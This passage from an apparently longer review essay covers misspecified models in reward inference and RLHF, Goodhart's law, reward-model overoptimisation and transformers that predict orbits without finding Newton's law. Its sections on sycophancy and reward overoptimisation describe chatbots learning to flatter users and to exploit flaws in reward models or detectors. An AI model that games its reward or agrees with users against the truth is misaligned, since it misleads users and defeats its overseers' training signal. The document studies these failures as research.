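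None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor (how much less a reward is worth for each step it lies in the future) or in the person's beliefs about what their actions lead to. This is a serious problem, because researchers' estimates of how strongly people discount vary widely. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would at least give a similar ranking, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) they proved that it can fail to do so.

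The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 when both rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated. If the model of behaviour uses even a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

To see why, suppose a walker can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. Starting from any reward function, we add 90 for going to the café and subtract 100 for the next step, from the café to home. If the walker's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90 and the two changes cancel, so his behaviour stays the same. If the learner uses a factor of 0.95, the loss counts as 95, and the café becomes 5 less attractive. The learner cannot tell from his behaviour which of the two functions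 he has, even though they differ under its own discount factor. With factors of 0.9 and 0.9001, changes of 90,000 and 100,000 would make a difference of 10. Carefully chosen changes of this kind can give two reward functions that produce identical behaviour but rank policies in nearly opposite orders. Any single answer must then be at least about 0.5 away from one of them.

Wrong beliefs about the effects of actions cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for stepping right, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight,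 stepping right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

A further theorem covers small differences between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model expects. Suppose lunch A is worth 100.01 and lunch B is worth 100. The Boltzmann model predicts that the employee will choose A 50.25% of the time, or 49.75% if the values are swapped. A tiny change in behaviour could therefore reverse the inferred ranking. The theorem shows that this can happen with any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward.

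These are worst-case results, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. A single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well for most people. Few people would have rewards like those in the café example, where a walker gains 90,000 on entering and loses 100,000 on leaving. The lunch reversal also does little harm, since someone who barely prefers A loses almost nothing by getting B. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding implausible reward functions in advance, but this requires being sure that the true one is not excluded.

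### When a better model gives a better answer

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also begins with a negative result. It proves that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can produce an error in the inferred reward more than half as large as the largest possible. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and the reward error by the squared distance between the reward's true and inferred parameters.

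In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but people with such a low $\theta$ greatly overrate a tiny interval of numbers around 1. Because the interval is so narrow, the learner's model of how people behave is almost exactly right, yet its estimate of $\theta$ is about as wrong as it could be.

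This bias sits exactly where the learner happened to look, and Hong and colleagues think that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice. They then proved that under certain conditions

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, E\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the real and assumed behaviour. The reward error therefore grows at most in proportion to the model error. Because the left side is a squared distance, a model error 100 times smaller guarantees a distance only 10 times smaller.

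One condition is that only one reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises cannot become attractive again as the parameter rises further. The constant $c$ measures how strongly this second condition holds. Hong and colleagues show that this natural-sounding condition can fail, using a simple 3-by-3 grid where moving up is the best action if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

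Hong and colleagues also bound the model error that results from a wrong discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. Both results can hold because Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, assume away the ambiguity that the café example relies on, and measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do have several best-fitting reward functions, and that the distance between reward functions is a poor guide to whether they agree. The lunch example supports the second objection. The wrong noise level changed the estimate by 1.1 without changing the ranking, whereas a change from 0.1 to −0.1 would reverse it. The bound can also be very loose. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, it allows a divergence of 80, which would mean that the model assigned almost no probability to the person's actual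 choices.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, because small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward every time. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward nearby, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues made the person impatient, or made them underestimate the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game.

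Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play would therefore tend to infer the wrong position for the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the learner a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank smoothly as the model approached the imitation.

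This is useful evidence that ordinary human clumsiness is not like the adversarial bias in the theorem. But the data came from the imitation program, so the last model in the series was exactly right and we would expect its error to be small. Real researchers don't know which changes will bring their model closer to the truth. The learner also had to find only one number, and nobody doubted that the players wanted to land on the pad. In the example of the employee's lunch, what he wants is the thing we have to infer.

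### Measuring the bias

Other researchers have tried to make the behavioural model more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models that allow for people's attitudes to risk, or for hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about the near future. It also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that improving the model reduces them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

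Recent work relaxes other assumptions. Most methods assume that a person behaves in the same way throughout, but a beginner's early choices may reflect ignorance more than taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the field with the methods that economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. It cites a result that behaviour determines the reward function exactly if some policy is already known to have an expected reward of zero in every situation. That would remove the ambiguity within a given behavioural model, but a model that left out the ticked box would still lead to an exact but wrong reward function.

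*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and using it to learn how to infer reward from behaviour. Earlier researchers had used known rewards to estimate particular features of a person, such as a driver's skill, which they judged by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles.

The canteen could similarly offer the employee two vouchers, where everyone agrees that the ticked one is worse by 1 on the learner's scale. If he keeps it 88% of the time, the log odds are 2, so the effect of the ticked box must be 3. Subtracting 3 from the 2.2 for lunch gives −0.8, the right answer. The method works here because the canteen makes the normative assumption that he wants the better voucher and keeps the worse one by mistake. It also assumes that a ticked box has the same effect on his choice of vouchers and lunches, which it could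 check only with lunches whose value to him it already knew.

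## Optimising a proxy that has the wrong form

The canteen's wrong estimate of what its employee likes, from the last section, does no harm as long as the canteen only predicts his orders, but it can once the canteen uses it to choose his lunch. The estimate is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one that matters. If a proxy comes from a model with the wrong form, optimising it can turn an error too small to notice into a large loss.

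Suppose that the true value of a fertiliser dose $x$ is $2x - x^2$, because a little helps the crop and too much poisons it. A farmer tries doses between 0 and 1 and fits a straight line to the results, like the observers of the parabola in the first section. The best line is $x + \frac16$, which has an R-squared of 0.94 and is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. He then uses a program to find the dose between 0 and 4 with the highest predicted value.

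The line keeps rising, so the program picks a dose of 4. The proxy value there is 4.17, but the true value is −8. The best dose is 1, with a true value of 1. Because 4 is the worst dose available, picking at random would have done better, with an average true value of −1.3.

Between doses of 0 and 1, a line can account for most of the effect of the $x^2$ term. But that term grows with the square of the dose, so the line's error increases rapidly beyond this range. At a dose of 4 the line is wrong by 12.17, 73 times its largest error in the range of the data.

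The same line would be harmless if the program searched a narrower range of doses. With an upper limit of 1, it would pick 1, which is the best dose. With a limit of 2 it would pick a dose worth 0, and with a limit of 3 a dose worth −3. As the limit rises from 0 to 4, the proxy value of the chosen dose rises steadily, while its true value rises until the limit reaches 1 and then falls.

### Goodhart's law

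Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The usual modern version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The farmer's mistake is an example of what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is model insufficiency, where the fitted relationship is simple and roughly right only in the observed region. Their example is a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small, which is what the farmer did. The other cause is a change of regime, where a model that is correct for the observed region can fail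 because the world works differently elsewhere. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain altitude.

Noise causes a milder problem, regressional Goodhart. Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An option whose proxy is 4 above average then has an expected true value only 2 above average, because noise accounts for half of its lead on average. Choosing the option with the highest proxy is still the best policy. An option whose proxy is 8 above average has an expected true value 4 above average, so with this kind of noise, more optimisation never lowers the expected true value.

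Deliberate gaming, or adversarial Goodhart, requires someone with different goals, and the farmer's example involved no such person. The standard story is that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In the remaining kind, causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. For example, if a teacher just changes her pupils' marks to higher ones, the marks no longer reflect what the pupils have learned.

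These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better measurement reduces noise, and better incentives may discourage gaming, but neither would have corrected the farmer's line.

### Reward models and the one-score assumption

Chatbot developers also optimise a fitted proxy, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually follows a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula in the last section:

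$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Here $a \succ b$ means that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $r$ is an answer's score. Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per answer explains every choice. The log odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ are $r(a) - r(b)$, so the log odds for $a$ over $c$ must equal the sum of those for $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$. If 73% of people prefer $a$ to $b$ and 73% prefer $b$ to $c$, the log odds are about 1 in each case, and under the model 88% must prefer $a$ to $c$. Four answers form six pairs, each with its own percentage, but the model has only three independent score differences to fit them.

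People's choices often depend on things that aren't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. Their example is a college-advice chatbot that could tell students about Pell Grants, US government aid for people with low incomes. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grants is then worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ per user on average. But each comparison counts equally, however much is at stake for the person making it, and 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grants. The reward model therefore scores mentioning them $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, lower than leaving them out, and the chatbot learns to leave them out.

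More comparisons would not correct this. If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot would be right to leave it out, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover average value from comparisons alone. Checking the residuals would not help either, because with only two answers the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices perfectly.

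With more answers, the highest-scoring one may serve everyone poorly. If developers compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders them by the average share of comparisons they win. Suppose half of the raters are beginners and half are experts. A simple explanation is worth 10 to beginners and nothing to experts, and a technical one is worth 10 to experts and nothing to beginners. A vague explanation is worth 1 to everyone, and a slightly worse copy of it is worth 0.9. The simple and technical explanations each win half of their comparisons. The vague one wins half of its comparisons against those two and all of them against the copy, so it wins two thirds overall and gets the highest score. Everyone then receives an answer worth 1, although always giving the simple explanation would be worth 5 on average, and matching the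 explanation to the reader would be worth 10.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the pooled ranking still matches average value if the hidden differences scatter the values of all answers in the same way. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences, which would help the low-income students, could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

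### A circle of preferences

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example in which no set of scores can fit. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the example, a user has a false belief and the chatbot has four possible answers. Answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, and $c$ and $d$ correct them. The chatbot gives these answers 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and pairs for comparison are drawn at the same rates. The last column of the table follows from the paper's best-fitting scores.

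| Pair | Share of all comparisons | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 16% | 49% | 43% |
| $a$ and $c$ | 9% | 41% | 40% |
| $a$ and $d$ | 3% | 13% | 50% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 47% | 36% | 47% |
| $b$ and $d$ | 16% | 98% | 58% |
| $c$ and $d$ | 9% | 6% | 60% |

Most raters prefer $c$ to $b$, $b$ to $d$, and $d$ to $c$, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the first two preferences would imply that 99% of raters prefer $c$ to $d$, but only 6% do. In the best fit, $c$ has the highest score, 0.15, and $d$ has the lowest, −0.28, mainly because $c$ usually beats $b$ and comparisons of those two make up nearly half of the data. An optimiser that maximises these scores will favour $c$, although 94% of raters prefer $d$ to $c$.

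The poor fit can also hide a bias. Averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the raters' log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted scores favour correction by about 0.07. If $a$ and $b$ were the corrections, the raters would favour correction and the scores would favour agreement. This part of the example is less convincing than the ranking of $c$ above $d$, because the 0.32 comes entirely from one lopsided pair, $b$ and $d$. By a simple count, the correcting answers win about 52% of the mixed comparisons, which matches the direction of the fitted scores. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the scores will favour agreement whenever the raters' preference for it is large enough compared with the average misfit.

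Their broader explanation of sycophancy does not depend on the model having the wrong form. They prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common if it appears more often in the highest-scoring answers than in the others. To test this, they took questions where a user pushes for a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

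Shapira and colleagues mainly blame raters who prefer answers that agree with the user, a preference that a perfectly fitting reward model would learn too. This explanation seems right for the general pattern, but the share of prompts that show it is uncertain because they used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

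### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They used its scores, which they called gold scores, to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models on these choices. They then optimised the smaller models' scores using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

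They measured how far the chatbot had drifted by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and original behaviour. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the average gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula for best-of-$n$ is the farmer's true curve.

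Gao and colleagues pointed out that simple noise in the reward model could not cause the fall, and attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might reward length itself, and the chatbot would keep making its answers longer after the extra length had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models of 2022 to game the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

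The experiment does not show that the reward models had the wrong form. A single gold score determined every comparison, so one score per answer could explain all of them. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem, which suggests that too little capacity or data caused part of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

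Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data cannot support any further gain, and more drift only risks overoptimisation. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ is about $\log n - 1$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about twice as many candidate answers.

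The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each reward model could reach grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The fit had an R-squared of 0.97 to 0.99 when the comparisons contained no noise. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted about as well. Either way, the score grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

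The new result means that the best stopping point moves outwards as the data grow. But the theory covers errors that come from having too few comparisons, and it assumes that the developer can make the best possible estimate from the data. In the experiments, one gold score again decided every comparison, so groups with conflicting preferences could not appear. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests on human preferences and on chatbots trained against the reward model. For the farmer, the best upper limit on the dose is 1 however many trials he runs between 0 and 1. If he allowed higher doses because he had more data, he would lose more.

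### Limiting drift

Developers usually limit drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the chatbot's divergence from the original. The farmer could do the same by subtracting $k(x - \frac12)^2$ from his line, which penalises doses far from the middle of his trials. The program would then pick $x = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2k}$. With $k = 1$ this is the best dose, 1. With $k = \frac14$ it is 2.5, which has a true value of −1.25, lower than the 0.75 he would get by staying at $\frac12$. With $k = 4$ the dose is safe but achieves less than half of the possible improvement. He can't determine which $k$ to use from his data or his line.

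Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of divergence. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found divergence to be a poor measure of the amount of optimisation. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling did, and a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while barely increasing divergence.

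A limit on drift is more useful if the developer collects new data before going further. If the farmer tried doses between 1 and 2 and fitted a new line to those results, its slope would be −1, and he would know to lower the dose. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total drift into $k$ rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Their calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that they did not test.

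### Estimating uncertainty

Distrusting high scores that are uncertain does not help the farmer if he measures uncertainty with the same line. As with the parabola, the line's standard errors shrink as he runs more trials. Subtracting two standard errors from every prediction then leaves the line rising, so the program still picks 4. Fitting ten lines to ten different samples and trusting only the results they share would not help either, because all ten would lead to the same dose.

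Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which using groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation. This result is plausible for flexible models whose scores are similar near the data and diverge further away. But these methods cannot remove an error that every model in the group shares, such as the assumption that all raters want the same thing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate how much an answer's value varies with the hidden context. Their reward models give each answer a range of possible scores. If people really disagree, the range stays wide however much data there is. They tested this on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves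 preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A model that learned a range of scores, and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so in 13.4%.

Using the low end of the range was essential, because without it the same model preferred harmful answers 32.1% of the time. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness (66.2% compared with 68.2%). But the test covered only the scores, and no chatbot was trained on them.

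### Using a richer model

The most direct remedy is to change the form. If the farmer adds an $x^2$ term, his model class includes the true relationship. With 100 trials between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, his estimate of the best dose would usually be within about 0.15 of the true value. This works because he happened to add the missing term. For the college chatbot, the equivalent would be to record each rater's income and let scores depend on it, but someone would first have to suspect that income matters.

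A reward model can also score several qualities of an answer separately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested reward models on prompts unlike those they had learned from, and used another reward model as the judge. Existing methods for preventing overoptimisation failed, including one that scored length separately from quality. Correcting for length also failed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Adding scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity helped in reinforcement learning. But such scores are expensive to collect, and in best-of-$n$ sampling, combining an ordinary reward model with a weak model of these scores worked worse than the ordinary model alone. Training both kinds of score together in a single network gave the best results.

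The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) that when aims may change, it is often better to train a system to make accurate predictions and apply preferences afterwards, provided that users can apply them well.

Developers who know of a particular bias can also correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. They do not test this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that can detect both explicit and implied agreement. This detector is itself a proxy, because it will make mistakes that a chatbot trained against it may learn to exploit.

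## Neural networks that predict orbits without finding the law of gravity

The farmer in the last section could repair his model because he happened to add the missing term. A large neural network can approximate almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, so its model class probably already contains the true one, or something very close to it. But a learner with such a model class can still settle on a different relationship that fits the same data, as in the first section's example of the straightened parabola.

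In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Newton's law later explained the ellipses and also applied to moons, comets and falling objects.

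### A network trained on simulated planets

They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. It reads a sequence of items, called tokens, and can use any of them to predict the next one. Training adjusts the network's 109 million parameters to make the correct next token more probable.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues recorded the positions of these bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The masses of the stars and planets varied from system to system, and the network never received them.

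On new systems, the network's predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999. A high R-squared is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Going by the errors in the paper, a rule that repeated each planet's last position would have an R-squared of about 0.998. But one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

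### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a method they called an inductive bias probe, which studies how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Many answers are consistent with so few examples, so the answers a learner tends to give reveal its inductive bias.

Vafa and colleagues' simplest test used a marker that starts at the first of five positions on a line and at each turn moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both leave it in the second position. They trained a transformer to predict the next move, then gave each position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network a little more on 100 labelled sequences. A network that generalises from the marker's position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and should not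 systematically give matching labels to sequences that end in different places.

The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary of its input, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

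For a planet and its star, the equivalent of the marker's position is a set of six numbers, called the state. These are the two masses and the planet's relative position and velocity, each of which has two coordinates. Under Newton's laws, the state determines the rest of the orbit. The probe then had five steps:

1. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets. Each paired 100 points from different orbits with a weighted sum of the six numbers, and the weights differed from one dataset to the next.
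2. They took a fresh copy of the trained network for each dataset and trained it further on those examples, which is called fine-tuning.
3. They collected all 100 copies' predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, they measured how similar the predictions were across the copies.
5. They did the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the six numbers directly, and compared the results.

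The measure of similarity in the fourth step was

$$I(x_i, x_j) = -E_D\left[\big(m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right],$$

where $m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ by the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. It is zero if the copies always give both inputs the same value, and becomes more negative as their predictions move apart. If the network generalised from the state, its similarities would match the oracle's. They did not. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

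### Looking for a law of force

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and looked for a formula that summarised its predictions. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations, such as multiplication and sines, for a short formula that fits. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including

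$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set, so the formulas probably differ because no short formula fitted the network's predictions well. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Vafa and colleagues drew, that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports it better. The first formula doesn't include the distance. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, that formula is practically a constant, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

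For comparison, they gave another learner the true state, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. This learner based each prediction on the two known cases with the most similar states. It contained no law, but its predictions were accurate enough for the search to find one. The test therefore measures whether a learner's predictions follow Newton's law, not whether the learner represents it. The test was also easier for this learner than for the transformer, which had to infer the masses and velocities from positions.

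Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots from 2025, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. They gave each one the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor.

### Enough of the board to find a legal move

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves with no picture of the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. In the inductive bias probe, however, it scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for telling boards apart, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

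They then fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. All five types of network they tested were also worse at distinguishing two boards if both allowed the same moves. This makes sense because the networks were trained to predict legal moves, and distinguishing such boards helps little with that until later in the game.

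The networks had still learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on Othello correctly predicted which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. A low probe score therefore does not mean that a network has learned nothing about the state.

### Unrelated bins and growing errors

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to three design choices. The first was cutting the coordinates into bins. A transformer represents each bin as a list of numbers, which are random when training starts. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than those for two bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

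Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well the network represented the coordinate. The probe tries to calculate the coordinate as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. In the original network, its R-squared was about 0.86. It could recover which quarter of a circular orbit a planet was in, but the positions within each quarter were badly scrambled. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map, though they concede that the map could be stored in some less direct way.

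In smaller experiments on sine waves, they found that the error in the map was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training points and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Fewer bins are easier to learn, but they also record positions less precisely.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced that result to a second problem, the accumulation of errors. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input, so a small error at one step leads to a larger one at the next. Some of the simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this accumulation by rounding each prediction to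 one of a fixed set of values.

They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

### A memory of two steps or a hundred

Even with both problems fixed, the network did not represent the force precisely. The third design choice was its context length, which is how many past positions it can use. Under Newton's laws, if the time step $\Delta t$ is short, two positions are enough to calculate the next:

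$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t.$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the Sun at step $t$. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the Sun's pull. Suppose $GM$ is 1, the time step is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without the Sun's pull, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The pull shifts it by 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

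With a longer memory, a network can instead use Kepler's approach. Every point on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies

$$|\mathbf{r}| = p - e_x x - e_y y,$$

where $p$ is the length that appeared in the equations for Mercury's orbit, and $e_x$ and $e_y$ describe how elongated the ellipse is and which way it points. Three positions determine these three numbers, and further positions help to average out errors. The network can then predict by following the ellipse, without calculating a force.

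Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the orbit's ellipse and the gravitational force in each one. With a context length of 100, the probes recovered the shape and direction of the ellipse with an R-squared of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With a context length of 2, they recovered the force with an R-squared of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. At lengths in between, the networks changed gradually from one pattern to the other.

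The networks with longer memories also made better predictions. A velocity calculated from two slightly wrong positions is unreliable, while an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is hardly affected by an error in any one of them. Someone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that encoded ellipses.

These results suggest that the original failure came mainly from inductive bias, not from a model class too narrow to contain the law. The network with a context of 100 could have ignored the 98 oldest positions and made the same computation as the network with a context of 2. Liu and colleagues got the network to represent the force by restricting what it could do. Similarly, giving the learner more inputs made the results worse in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

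### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

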